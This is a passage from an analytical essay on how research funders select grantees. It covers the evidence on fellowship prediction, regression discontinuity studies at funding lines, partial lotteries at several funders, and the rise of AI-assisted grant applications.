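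Studies of other career grants show similar results. *Early career grants, performance, and careers* (Van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2015) examined whether winners of Dutch early-career grants later performed at the excellent level the funder expected. Gallo and Glisson count it among the studies in which winners later did at least modestly better than rejected applicants, but also among those that found little or no difference between winners and rejected applicants with similar scores or records. In Germany's Emmy Noether programme, for researchers about to lead their first group, 52% of applicants won, and winners and losers differed little in publications and citations. Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin suggest that the programme's strict eligibility rules may have contributed to this, in which case much of the filtering happened before any reviewer read an application.

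### What an application reveals

According to Gallo and Glisson, earlier citations are among the strongest known predictors of later ones. The data on rejected applicants show roughly how strong this link is. None of these applicants won the award, so it can't have caused the pattern. The table compares the best rejected applicants, whom the researchers chose for their earlier citations, with the average for all rejected applicants.

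| Programme | Citations to papers from before applying | Citations to papers from after applying |
|---|---|---|
| EMBO fellowships | 2.5 times the average | 1.6 times |
| EMBO Young Investigators | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Dutch psychology | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| Dutch economics | 3.3 times | 1.9 times |

Much of the advantage faded, as expected if a strong early record is partly luck, but a useful part of it remained. The EMBO committee's fellows later received 1.5 times the citations of the average rejected applicant. Sorting applicants by past citations therefore seems to work about as well as an interview, panel scores and a debate, at least if citations are the goal. However, the comparison makes sorting look better than it would be in practice, because the counts include citations made after the application. A postdoctoral applicant has typically published only a handful of papers,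 and few people have had time to cite them by the year of the application.

There is less evidence about the other contents of an application. The Boehringer study examined what was associated with the board's decisions on 134 postdoctoral applicants. The interviewer's rating mattered most. The board funded an estimated 62% of those the interviewer marked "definite award", about a third of those marked "award" and about 1% of those marked "no award". Having more published papers also helped. The applicant's PhD grade, age and number of reference letters made no significant difference. The study didn't analyse what the letters said, or test whether a good interview or a warm letter predicts a good career.

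Factors unrelated to merit may influence a board's decisions. For the foundation's doctoral fellowships, the same study estimated that men had a 16% chance of success, compared with 7% for women with similar grades and ratings. It found no significant difference among postdoctoral applicants, but that sample was far smaller.

Klaus and del Álamo tested a range of indicators available to EMBO's reviewers in 2007, including some that earlier studies had not examined closely. They concluded that the indicators did not predict well enough how careers would develop. If that is right, more careful reviewing would not help much, because applications contain little of the information needed to predict how shortlisted applicants will differ in ten years. A funder would need new kinds of information, such as results from a trial period or a work sample.

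### Did the fellowship make the winners?

As with grants, the award itself may have caused some of the winners' lead. If so, some winners counted as successes would have fallen short without it, and the true false-positive rate is higher than 37%. The false-negative rate would also be unreliable, because rejected applicants had to match a median that the award had raised, and some who fell short might have reached it with the same help. However, some rejected applicants surely won other fellowships, which Bornmann and his co-authors could not track.

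The fellowship's own effect could explain the whole 1998 result. If just 20 of the 130 winners succeeded because of the fellowship, only 62 (48%) would have succeeded without it. That is the same rate as among the rejected, so the committee would have shown no ability to predict who would succeed.

The effect may have been smaller than that. Papers that EMBO's winners published before applying had 53% more citations than those of rejected applicants. For later papers the gap was 22%. A large benefit from the fellowship should have kept the gap wide, but early leads ordinarily shrink, which could hide a smaller benefit. For the Young Investigators, the gap in average h index grew from 0.8 before the application to 2.0 after it. Either that committee saw promise that wasn't yet visible in the publications, or its award helped, and we can't tell which from these data.

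*Getting off to a flying start?*, by Non and van Honk, tests the effect of winning more directly. It compares applicants close to the funding line for Rubicon, a Dutch grant that sends early-career researchers abroad, and finds that winning had no significant effect on publications, citations or the chance of leaving academia. If EMBO's fellowships worked similarly, most of the winners' modest lead comes from selecting stronger applicants, and the measured error rates are about right.

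### More applicants for each fellowship

In *Selecting the best..from the best*, del Álamo (2026) reports that EMBO funded roughly half of its fellowship applicants in the 1970s, 23% in 2001 and 16% in 2015. The European Union received nearly 17,000 applications for its Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships in 2025 and funded fewer than 10% of them. The cutoff for funding in the life sciences was 96.8 points out of 100. Del Álamo, who now trains applicants, doubts that anyone can measure the "quality" of a researcher to a tenth of a point. He thinks that when evaluators can't find real differences between applicants, they fall back on paper counts, journal prestige and personal preference.

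We can use the model to estimate how this competition affects the error rates. Suppose half of all applicants would succeed and the committee's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with success. If the funder supports half the applicants, 56% of its winners succeed, and it rejects 44% of the applicants who would have succeeded. If it supports one in ten, 64% of its winners succeed, but it rejects 87% of those who would have succeeded. The funder would see slightly better fellows each year and might conclude that its selection was working well, since it seldom hears about the people it rejected.

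EMBO's fellowships now receive more than 1,700 applications a year, and reviewers' workload has become a problem. At a 2026 workshop on its selection criteria, participants discussed recruiting more reviewers and testing AI tools. EMBO has also decided to allow each researcher only one application, a rule that applies to proposals submitted after 22 January 2027. This should reduce the number of applications, but it also removes the easiest way to correct a wrong rejection, which was to let the applicant try again with a committee that might well have decided differently.

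## Applicants just above and just below the funding line

EMBO's fellows did slightly better than the applicants it rejected, but this could reflect good selection, the benefit of the fellowship itself, or both. Awarding funding at random would isolate its effect, but few funders want to do that, so economists compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost.

### Slopes and jumps

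If a funder scores 300 applicants and funds the top 60, the 60th and 61st will have almost the same score. Reviewers' scores vary enough that another panel could easily have reversed their order. If the narrow winners of many competitions end up doing much better than the narrow losers, the award is the likely reason, because very little else separates the two groups.

Economists call this method regression discontinuity. They plot applicants' later success against their scores and look for a sudden jump at the funding line. The size of the jump estimates the effect of the award. The slope on either side of the line reflects how well reviewers can predict success, because the applicants there got different scores but the same decision.

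The comparison is fair only if applicants can't nudge themselves over the line and the funder doesn't move the line to let in a favourite. Researchers therefore check that the two groups had similar records before the decision.

Some funders, including NIH, don't follow their scores strictly. Suppose scoring just above the line instead of just below it raises an applicant's chance of funding from 20% to 80% and their later citations by 6 on average. Since the chance of funding rose by 60 percentage points, receiving an award would add about 10 citations (6 ÷ 0.6). Economists call this version "fuzzy". Both versions measure the effect only for applicants near the line, and an award might do more or less for the very best applicants.

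### Dutch early-career grants

The Dutch research council's Veni grant gives €250,000 to researchers who have recently finished a PhD, and the council awards it strictly by score. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) followed the careers of applicants. The table compares those one or two ranks above the funding line with those one or two ranks below it.

| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
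|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Four years after the decision, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, and the winners' total was more than twice the losers', even without counting the Veni grant. Sociologists use the term "Matthew effect" for early success making later success more likely, whether or not the person deserved it more.

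Part of the gap arose because some unsuccessful applicants didn't enter the next competition. Bol and colleagues found that leaving academia or the country didn't explain this.

By a rough calculation from the percentages in the table, the narrow losers' lower application rate explains roughly a third to a half of the gap in mid-career grants. Among applicants for those grants, 44% of narrow winners succeeded (26 out of 59), compared with 25% of narrow losers (10 out of 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of all narrow losers would have won a grant instead of 10%, closing 30% of the gap. If instead the winners had applied only as often as the losers and still succeeded 44% of the time, about 18% of all narrow winners would have won one, closing 52% of the gap. The application rate could explain less than this, since the losers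 who didn't apply may have had weaker prospects than those who did.

The rest of the gap comes from the winners' higher success rate when they did apply. Better research doesn't seem to be the reason, since Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications, citations or h index at the funding line. The earlier award may have impressed later reviewers, or the grant may have given winners time to write a better proposal.

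Higher-ranked applicants had better publication records, but the relationship was the same before and after the competition. The reviewers may therefore have told the council little that it couldn't have learned from the applicants' CVs.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), a British study of early-career medical awards, found a similar pattern. Winners went on to raise more research income than losers, but their academic output was no different overall. Among women, however, winners gained more in citations than losers.

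Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came to being funded. This takes almost no effort, and it might stop someone who missed by one rank from concluding that they have no chance.

### NIH applicants who narrowly missed

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. All applied between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first NIH application. The groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics before the decision, including past publications, hit papers and the standing of their institutions.

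The near misses were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, meaning that they never again applied for or received an NIH grant. A year after the decision, the share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower than among the narrow winners. The fuzzy comparison put the extra chance of disappearing over ten years at 12.6%. (Some of these people will have carried on doing science with other money.)

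But among those who stayed, the near misses had a higher share of hit papers than the winners, and published about the same number of papers per person. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The gap was similar in the next five years. The near misses received an average of $0.29 million less NIH money in the first five years. That is much less than the $1.3 million an average R01 was worth, so they must have won a good deal of other NIH funding soon after their rejection.

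The advantage mostly disappears when we count everyone who applied. Papers by the near misses who remained were hits 21% more often than those by the narrow winners, but at least 11% fewer of the near misses remained. The near misses therefore produced at most about 7% more hits per original applicant.

### Did rejection improve them, or just remove the weakest?

Wang and colleagues concluded that attrition explained part of the gap between near misses and narrow winners, but not all of it. Weaker scientists may have given up after a rejection, which would have raised the average of those who were left. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners from the data until the same share of each group remained. They removed the winners with the fewest hits and the most papers, which raised the winners' hit rate more than ordinary attrition probably would have. The near misses' odds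 of producing a hit were still 17% higher. Wang and colleagues concluded that failure may also have taught people something or made them try harder.

This test can fail if winners leave for reasons unrelated to their work. Suppose both groups start with 100 people and the same distribution of ability. Ten winners leave at random, and the 21 weakest near misses leave. We then remove the 11 weakest remaining winners, leaving 79 people in each group. The remaining winners are on average at about the 56th percentile of ability and the remaining near misses at about the 60th, even though rejection did not improve anyone's ability.

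The definition of "active" makes this more likely because it depends on what people did after the decision. A rejected scientist whose next few papers go well has more reason to try NIH again than one whose papers go badly. Records from before the decision wouldn't reveal this, so the similarity between the remaining near misses and winners on those records does little to rule it out. Wang and colleagues got the same result when they counted as active everyone who was still publishing, which supports their interpretation.

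The statistical evidence is also weaker than the many p-values below 0.001 suggest, because those tests treat each paper as independent, and one prolific scientist can account for dozens of papers. In the fuzzy comparison of people, the p-values are 0.041 for the hit rate, 0.046 for citations and 0.098 for the number of hits per person.

So it isn't clear that rejection made anyone a better scientist, but it is much clearer that NIH was not separating better scientists from worse ones at the funding line. Wang and colleagues also compared the near misses with applicants who had won comfortably. The comfortable winners had much better records before the decision, but the two groups performed about equally well over the next ten years.

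### Postdoctoral awards

Winning a grant sometimes raises scientific output. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000 and found that winning one led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a 20% increase.

An ordinary regression gave about the same estimate as the comparison at the funding line. We would expect this if reviewers had little ability to pick the more productive applicants from among those who were similar on the factors the regression adjusted for.

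If EMBO's fellowship increased winners' output of papers by 20%, as NIH's did, its 1998 winners' 31% lead in papers would have been only about 9% without it, and most of the lead would come from the award. The Rubicon study suggests the opposite. Nobody has compared EMBO's own applicants just above and just below the funding line, so the award's share of the lead could be anywhere from none to most.

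*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) estimates that NIH's postdoctoral awards also raise the chance of eventually getting an R01 grant by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points.

### Officials who ranked energy start-ups

The US Department of Energy runs competitions for small firms on narrow topics such as solar-powered desalination. A typical competition has about 11 applicants and one or two awards. Outside scientists review the applications and department officials rank them. A separate office then decides how many to fund, and the officials don't know where the funding line will fall when they rank the applications.

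Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared firms on either side of the funding line and found that a first-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports that a $150,000 grant raised this chance from 10% to 19%, and the chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%.

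Howell also tested whether better-ranked firms did better than worse-ranked firms that had received the same decision, and found that they didn't. In a later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), she describes rank as "entirely uninformative about outcomes".

This is stronger evidence against ranking than most of the NIH studies provide. Few firms win, so the test mostly compares rejected firms with one another and covers more than a narrow band at the top. With about 5,000 ranked applications, it would probably have detected a correlation as small as 0.05.

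However, officials seem to have ranked only the firms they considered "fundable". If so, they had already filtered out the weakest. They were also judging scientific strength and cost, not just commercial prospects, and may have been better at judging those than at guessing which firms investors would like.

Part of the problem may be that the officials tended to favour the firms that gained least from a grant. The strongest predictor of a firm's rank was how many grants it had already won from the same programme at other government agencies. With each previous award, the effect of a new one on a firm's patents (weighted by citations) fell by 20%.

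Winning could also have helped by impressing investors, as it may have impressed later reviewers in the Netherlands. Howell doubts this because investors could see who had won but not the ranks, and if the ranks don't predict how well a firm will do, neither does the award. She thinks firms used the money to build and test prototypes, which gave investors something to judge. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists she interviewed agreed that the award itself was not an endorsement. Santoleri et al. studied European grants to small firms and found that firms that received an official "quality stamp" but no money did not improve.

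### A funder with no skill

If Howell is right, the department's officials could look at their winners' venture capital and patents, see that they were well ahead of the losers', and conclude that they were good at picking firms. They would be wrong. The winners' lead over the losers is the sum of two parts:

winners' lead = effect of the award on the winners + the lead they would have had without it.

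Only the second part has anything to do with selection.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a funder for 200 grants. Each has a 30% chance of success without a grant and a 45% chance with one. The funder scores the applications at random and funds the top 200. Now suppose a second funder's grants have no effect, but its reviewers are skilled enough to choose people who average a 45% chance of success and reject people who average 30%.

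| | Random scores, useful grants | Skilled reviewers, useless grants |
|---|---|---|
| Winners who succeed | 90 of 200 (45%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Rejected applicants who succeed | 240 of 800 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Winners who would have succeeded without a grant | 60 (30%) | 90 (45%) |
| Rejected applicants who would have succeeded with a grant | 360 (45%) | 240 (30%) |
| Jump in the success rate at the funding line | 15 points | none |

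A funder that follows only its grantees sees just the first row. If it also follows the applicants it rejected, it sees the second row but still can't tell which kind of funder it is. Nobody can observe the next two rows, which would settle the question, but the funder can settle it by measuring the jump at the funding line.

The mistake could be large. If the funder with random scores assumed that its grants had no effect and used the model of noisy review to estimate its reviewers' skill, it would get a correlation of about 0.23 with later success, when the true figure is zero. EMBO's error rates imply a correlation of about 0.2, so on their own they don't show that its committee had any skill.

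The count of false negatives is wrong as well. Of the people rejected by the funder with random scores, 360 would have succeeded with a grant, but the funder would find that 240 succeeded without one and might count those as its mistakes.

The funder with random scores should stop paying for reviews and spend the money on more grants, while the other should keep its reviewers and find out why its grants achieve nothing.

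### Measuring skill separately

To measure selection separately from the effect of funding, a funder has to compare people who received the same decision. NIH's stimulus grants allowed this comparison among people who all got money. The normally funded projects led the stimulus-funded ones in highly cited papers, which probably reflects some skill among the reviewers.

The other option is to compare rejected applicants with one another, as Howell mostly did. A funder can easily do this from its own files by checking whether the rejected applicants it scored highly went on to do better than those it scored poorly. None of them received the award, so it can't have caused the difference. Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.22 between scores and citations for rejected NeurIPS papers, which suggests that the reviewers had modest predictive skill, whereas Howell found none.

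In the Dutch and British studies, winning a grant clearly increased later funding but had little effect on publications or citations. For a funder that can follow only its grantees, later grants and professorships are therefore especially poor evidence that its panel chose well, because the panel's own decision helped to produce them. The same problem arises when the funder of a career-transition grant, in AI safety or any other field, counts how many of its grantees found jobs in that field.

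## Funders that screen applications and then draw lots

A few funders award some grants at random, but only among applications that have passed a review. The table shows how four of them run the draw and what is known about the research that followed.

| Funder | Size of grant | Who enters the draw | Evidence on research results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Research Council of New Zealand | NZ$150,000 | Every application that most of its three assessors pass | A small trial of what the grant achieves, with inconclusive results |
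| Volkswagen Foundation | Up to €120,000 | Every proposal the jury considers fundable | Drawn and jury-chosen projects published equally often |
| British Academy | Up to £10,000 | Every application above a quality threshold (about 60%) | None yet |
| Swiss National Science Foundation | Varies by scheme | Only proposals too close to the funding line to separate | No outcome evaluation |

### New Zealand's strict filter

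The Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots in 2013, before any other major government funder. It uses the lottery only for its Explorer Grants, which take up about 2% of its spending and support untested ideas that might transform health research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. Applicants submit a six-page anonymous proposal. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable. Applications with at least two yes votes get a random number from a spreadsheet, and the council funds them in the order of those numbers until the money runs out.

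The scheme was mostly a strict filter. From 2013 to 2019 the council received 394 applications. The panels rejected 308 of them, the draw eliminated 30, and 56 won grants. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money to fund every application that passed.

The council still runs the scheme, and researchers at one university won seven of the 2026 grants, according to the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026). Applications must now also be likely to advance Māori health, and the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) drop the committee meeting that used to reconsider some split votes. Discussion did little to improve agreement between panels in the experiments described earlier, so dropping the meeting probably reduces accuracy very little.

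Because chance alone separated winners from losers, comparing the two groups measures the effect of the grant without the assumptions needed at a funding line. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, summarises a trial that followed 88 of these researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). Both intervals include no effect, and the interval for papers also includes the 20% increase that NIH's postdoctoral grants produced. Adrian Barnett, one of the trial's authors, wrote on the blog Median Watch that the trial was smaller than the team had hoped and that repeat applications complicated it. Someone who loses one draw can enter the next, which would make a difference between the groups harder to detect.

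The trial doesn't test the panels' judgement, since it left out everyone they rejected. It also doesn't compare the draw with a ranking, because the council never ranked the applications.

### A jury's favourites against a draw

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, did make that comparison. Its programme "Experiment!" supported risky projects in science and engineering from 2013 to 2021, making 183 grants from more than 5,000 applications. *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, Knoke's article for the foundation, describes the procedure it used from 2017. Staff first cut each round's applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120. A jury that didn't know who had written the proposals decided which were fundable and picked the best 15 to 20. Then all the fundable proposals, including the jury's picks, went into a lottery, and the foundation drew as many as the jury had picked.

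In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a report on a talk by the programme's director, adds that the groups were similar in patents and effects on careers. The foundation concluded that the draw had not lowered quality.

That is too confident. The programme made only 183 awards, so neither group can have had many more than 90 projects. Comparing groups of that size would reliably detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more, such as 60% against 80%. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants and a correlation of 0.5 between scores and quality, ranking beat filtering followed by a lottery by 12 points (87 successes against 63 for every 200 grants). The foundation could easily have missed a difference of that size. Publishing something is also an easy standard to meet, and a jury that is no better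 than chance at avoiding failures might still be better than chance at finding exceptional projects.

The draw changed who won. Women submitted one in six of the winning proposals before 2017 and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applications. Knoke attributes this to the larger number of early-career winners, since more women are early-career researchers than professors. The jury reviewed anonymous proposals, so it can't simply have favoured well-known names, though it may have preferred the way experienced researchers write.

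The foundation's staff rejected around five in six applications before the jury saw any, cutting roughly 600 a round to a shortlist of about 100. Comparing the jury's picks with those drawn by lot therefore can't show whether the staff chose well.

### More applicants at the British Academy

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has a much easier filter. Since 2022 its fellows have checked each application for a Small Research Grant against a quality threshold, and the academy draws lots among those that pass. About 60% pass, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round it made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, so an applicant who passed the threshold had about one chance in three.

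Applications have roughly doubled, from about 600 a round before the draw was introduced. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, since ChatGPT appeared in the same year and made applications easier to write. To account for this, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025, *Did the switch to using partial randomisation…*) compared the scheme with the academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships. They estimate that introducing the draw brought in about 500 extra applicants a year.

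The academy also reports more diverse winners. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards before the change, compared with 19% of applications and 17% of awards after it. Their share of awards rose because more of them applied. The gap of two percentage points stayed the same, and since a draw can't favour anyone, the gap after the change must come from the threshold stage or from luck. This fits an earlier analysis, reported by Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky-dip for research funding*, which found that random allocation would not have changed the mix of winners by gender, ethnicity or institution in previous rounds. The draw seems to have encouraged applications from people who expected to lose under ordinary review, whether or not that review was biased against them.

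Nobody knows yet whether the research is better or worse. The grants last up to two years, so the academy decided that three years was too short to judge the research and extended the trial to 2028.

### The Swiss method

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance much more sparingly. It first tried a draw in a scheme that sent doctoral students abroad, and in 2021 it allowed draws in all its schemes, according to *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?* ("Should lotteries partly replace funding decisions?") by Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel (2023). Rachel Heyard and colleagues published the foundation's statistical method in 2022.

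The method starts from a version of the model of noisy review that also allows for some reviewers being harsher than others. From all the scores, the model estimates where each proposal stands and gives a range of plausible positions. The funder then takes these steps:

1. Put the proposals in order of their estimated positions. If there is money for k grants, the position of the k-th proposal becomes the provisional funding line.
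2. Fund every proposal whose whole range is above the line.
3. Reject every proposal whose whole range is below it.
4. Draw lots for the remaining grants among the proposals whose ranges include the line.

Suppose a funder has money for four grants. Two proposals are clearly above the funding line, and the ranges of five others include it. The funder draws lots among those five for the remaining two grants, so each has a 40% chance. The funder also has to decide how much certainty to require, which the data alone can't determine. Requiring more certainty widens the ranges and puts more proposals into the draw.

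This addresses a common complaint about lotteries, that they treat outstanding and merely adequate proposals alike. But Goldberg and colleagues proved that a funder who trusts a statistical model of its scores does not need to draw lots. In the example, the model might put the five proposals' chances of belonging in the true top four at 65%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 15%. Funding the first two would give 1.15 correct choices on average, while drawing two at random would give 0.8. The Swiss draw gives up that gain, even though the funder has already paid for the reviews and built the model. The draw makes more sense if the funder doubts the model's finer estimates, or wants to treat applicants alike when there is little evidence to separate them.

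No one has evaluated whether the proposals that won Swiss draws did as well as those the funder would otherwise have picked. Mutz and colleagues complained in 2023 that few studies had tested the effects of any lottery scheme, and the evidence from the other three funders shows that little has changed since.

### The arguments for and against

Fang and Casadevall propose a lottery among the top fifth of applications, arguing that if reviewers can't put those applications in order, drawing lots is no less accurate. Mutz and colleagues describe three conditions under which a draw makes sense: several options are about equally good, no legitimate reason remains for preferring one of them, and illegitimate reasons, such as the applicant's sex or nationality, might otherwise decide the matter. The second condition is the hardest to meet because average scores usually still carry some information.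 Wang found that choosing among rejected conference papers by average score beat choosing at random.

Gross and Bergstrom argue that ranked competitions waste applicants' time, which could be true even if reviewers ranked well. In a ranked competition, polishing a proposal helps an applicant only if it moves them above someone else. If ten people compete for two grants, and each spends another five days improving their proposal by the same amount, the order stays the same and they have lost 50 days between them. When a funder uses a threshold and a draw, an applicant who is sure of passing the threshold has no reason to spend those extra days.

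In Liu and colleagues' survey of applicants in New Zealand, 75% said the draw made no difference to how long they spent on their applications, 16% said they spent less time and 5% said they spent more. The median applicant spent ten days. At that rate, the 394 applications for 56 grants took about 70 days of applicants' time for each grant awarded. Only 39% of those invited replied, but their answers are believable because the panels rejected nearly four-fifths of applications, and few applicants could be sure of reaching the draw.

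An easier filter should reduce the time each applicant spends, but the British Academy's experience suggests that it also attracts more applicants. If applications double, each has to take half as long for the total time to stay the same. Reviewers can also check an application against a threshold faster than they can rank it, but the academy's fellows now have twice as many to check.

A funder could instead hold the draw first. *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first* simulates a scheme in which chance decides who goes forward and reviewers then check those applications against a standard rather than ranking them. This could spare most applicants from writing a full application, but the funder would never read many of the best ideas.

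In New Zealand, 63% of applicants thought a draw was acceptable for Explorer Grants, but only 40% thought so for other kinds of grant. Several said they would support wider use if the funder first picked out the exceptional applications and drew lots among the rest. Among applicants who already knew their own results, 78% of winners approved of a draw for Explorer Grants, compared with 44% of those whom the panels had rejected.

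Critics think funders that draw lots are avoiding their job. Nauta (2026) opens *Lottery proposals* with a parody of a grant application full of fashionable words, and argues that science will suffer as funding agencies discourage expert judgement. This is a better argument against weak filters than against draws. A draw does limited damage if experts have read the proposals and rejected the empty ones. But if the filter only catches proposals that look bad, a fluent but empty one has the same chance as the best in the pool.

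### Two flaws in common designs

People who favour lotteries disagree about how to run them. Goldberg and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that a draw among all proposals above a threshold can fund a weaker proposal and reject a clearly better one.

Suppose a funder has two grants to award and three proposals. Reviewers give proposal A between 8 and 10 points, B between 5 and 7, and C between 4 and 6. Any proposal whose range reaches the threshold of 5 enters the draw, so all three do. There is a one-in-three chance that B and C win and A gets nothing, even though A's lowest score was higher than any score for B or C.

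Goldberg and colleagues propose that a funder never choose a proposal over one whose range is entirely higher. When ranges overlap, their method sets each proposal's odds of being funded so that the funder does as well as possible under the least favourable order the ranges allow. In the example, the funder would fund A and toss a coin between B and C. In simulations based on Swiss proposals and on papers from two machine-learning conferences, the method's selections were about as good on average as those of existing methods, and better in the worst case.

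The Swiss method doesn't have this flaw, because every range in its draw includes the funding line and so overlaps with all the others. New Zealand's scheme has a mild form of it, because an application that all three assessors passed has the same odds as one that passed by two votes to one. The Volkswagen Foundation reduced the problem by funding the jury's favourites regardless of the draw.

The second flaw is that a single point can greatly change the chances of applications near a threshold, even though a draw is supposed to make small differences in scores matter less. In an example from a 2026 paper by Goldberg and colleagues, eight candidates compete for two awards. The strongest gets one outright, and the next two draw lots for the other, with a 50% chance each. If one reviewer gives the fourth-placed candidate one more point, that candidate enters the draw. Their chance rises from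 zero to 33%, and the other two candidates' chances fall from 50% to 33%.

Their remedy is to let the odds rise gradually with the score. Candidate i, with score uᵢ, gets the chance

pᵢ = w·uᵢ + b,

except that anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. The funder chooses the slope w, and b is whatever number makes the chances add up to the number of grants. Take four candidates with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, two grants, and a slope of 2. Then b is −0.6, and the chances are 0, 20%, 80% and 100%. If the second candidate's score rises by 0.1, b becomes −0.7 and that candidate's chance rises from 20% to 30%, while the third candidate's falls from 80% to 70%. A steeper slope brings the result closer to a ranking, and a flatter one brings it closer to a pure lottery.

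This objection applies even more strongly to ordinary ranking, where one point at the funding line can raise an applicant's chance from zero to 100%. It is therefore a reason to design draws better, not to go back to ranking. The gradual rule also treats scores as meaningful measurements, so a funder that adopted lots because it distrusted its scores might not want to tie the odds to them so closely.

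### Applications written with AI

All of these schemes depend on an effective filter, which generative AI may be weakening. Twelve funders received 57% more applications on average in 2025 than in 2022, according to a study reported in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). For the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, the increase was 142%.

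The EU rejects any fellowship proposal that scores below 70 out of 100, then ranks the rest. According to Bulla and Mikula, in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, about 20% of proposals used to score below 70, but only about 5% did in the latest round. The European Commission's table for 2025 implies about 6% across all panels, with the highest share, 15%, in the main economics panel. In the main life sciences panel, nearly half of the 3,368 proposals scored 90 or more. About 160 scored from 96 to just under 97, and the funding line fell within that range.

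Bulla and Mikula blame AI writing tools, which they think have made how good a proposal looks an unreliable guide to how good the science is. They don't prove it, and the timing doesn't fit neatly. ChatGPT came out in 2022, but Munger notes in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that scores were very steady from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped in 2025. Applicants may have been slow to adopt the tools, or the tools may have become good enough only recently. But it is hard to think of another explanation for scores rising so sharply in a year when applications grew by 64%, since a rush of new applicants would normally bring in more weak proposals.

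AI could make ranking harder if it improves weak proposals more than strong ones, because real differences would shrink while reviewers disagreed as much as before. If every proposal improved by the same amount, scores would rise but the order would stay the same. Reviewers may also have recognised weak applications partly by their muddled writing and missing sections, which AI can fix without improving the research. Nearly all the evidence that reviewers can filter comes from applications that people wrote without AI, so it may not hold for much longer.

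Bulla and Mikula suggest lotteries as a response, but by their own figures this is difficult because so few proposals score below the threshold of 70. If the EU had drawn lots in 2025 among every proposal that scored at least 70, about 15,800 proposals would have entered for 1,610 fellowships, each with a 10.2% chance. If it had drawn lots among all the applicants without reading any proposals, each would have had a 9.6% chance. Even if 20% of proposals had still fallen below the threshold, the rest would have had only a 12% chance.

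A funder could partly fix this by rejecting a fixed share of applications, such as the lower-scored half, instead of everything below a set score. That keeps the filter strict as scores rise, but it doesn't restore information the scores have lost. To recover it, a funder needs evidence that AI can't easily produce for an applicant, such as an interview.

### Britain's alternatives to the lottery

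UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, is also flooded with applications but has mostly chosen other solutions. In September 2026 it announced eight measures, which began to take effect in October. It wants to at least halve grant processing times by 2031. None of the eight measures is a lottery, though programme directors get more freedom to choose methods.

The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience* (2025) describes simulations and trials of drawing lots among fundable applications near the cutoff. It concludes that the evidence is "insufficient" to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool. That is a fair reading of the results from New Zealand, Germany and Britain, which show that draws are workable but not that they improve research or save much time.

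The unit was more impressed by distributed peer review, in which the applicants in a round review one another's proposals. It shortened the process by about three months, making it 53% to 65% faster than a typical UKRI competition. Getting many reviews of each proposal also became much easier. Agreement rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a close match, since 0.4 for three reviewers implies about 0.18 for one and 0.67 for nine.

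Such a large gain in reliability would help a funder rank, not just filter. But if every proposal gets nine reviews, every applicant has to write nine, which takes time from their research rather than money from the funder's budget. Applicants also have a reason to mark down their rivals. Agreement among nine competitors doesn't prove that they picked the best science, and neither does agreement within a panel. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes a better test, a 2024 competition in which applicants and an ordinary panel judged the same round and the foundation committed to funding both groups' choices. Following those projects would show whose choices turned out better.

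UKRI is also testing whether its staff can reject some applications before outside experts see them. This is the cheapest way to filter, and the Volkswagen Foundation relied heavily on it. UKRI could measure the false negatives by sending a random sample of the applications its staff would reject to full review. If reviewers would fund hardly any of them, the staff are at least rejecting applications that experts would also reject.

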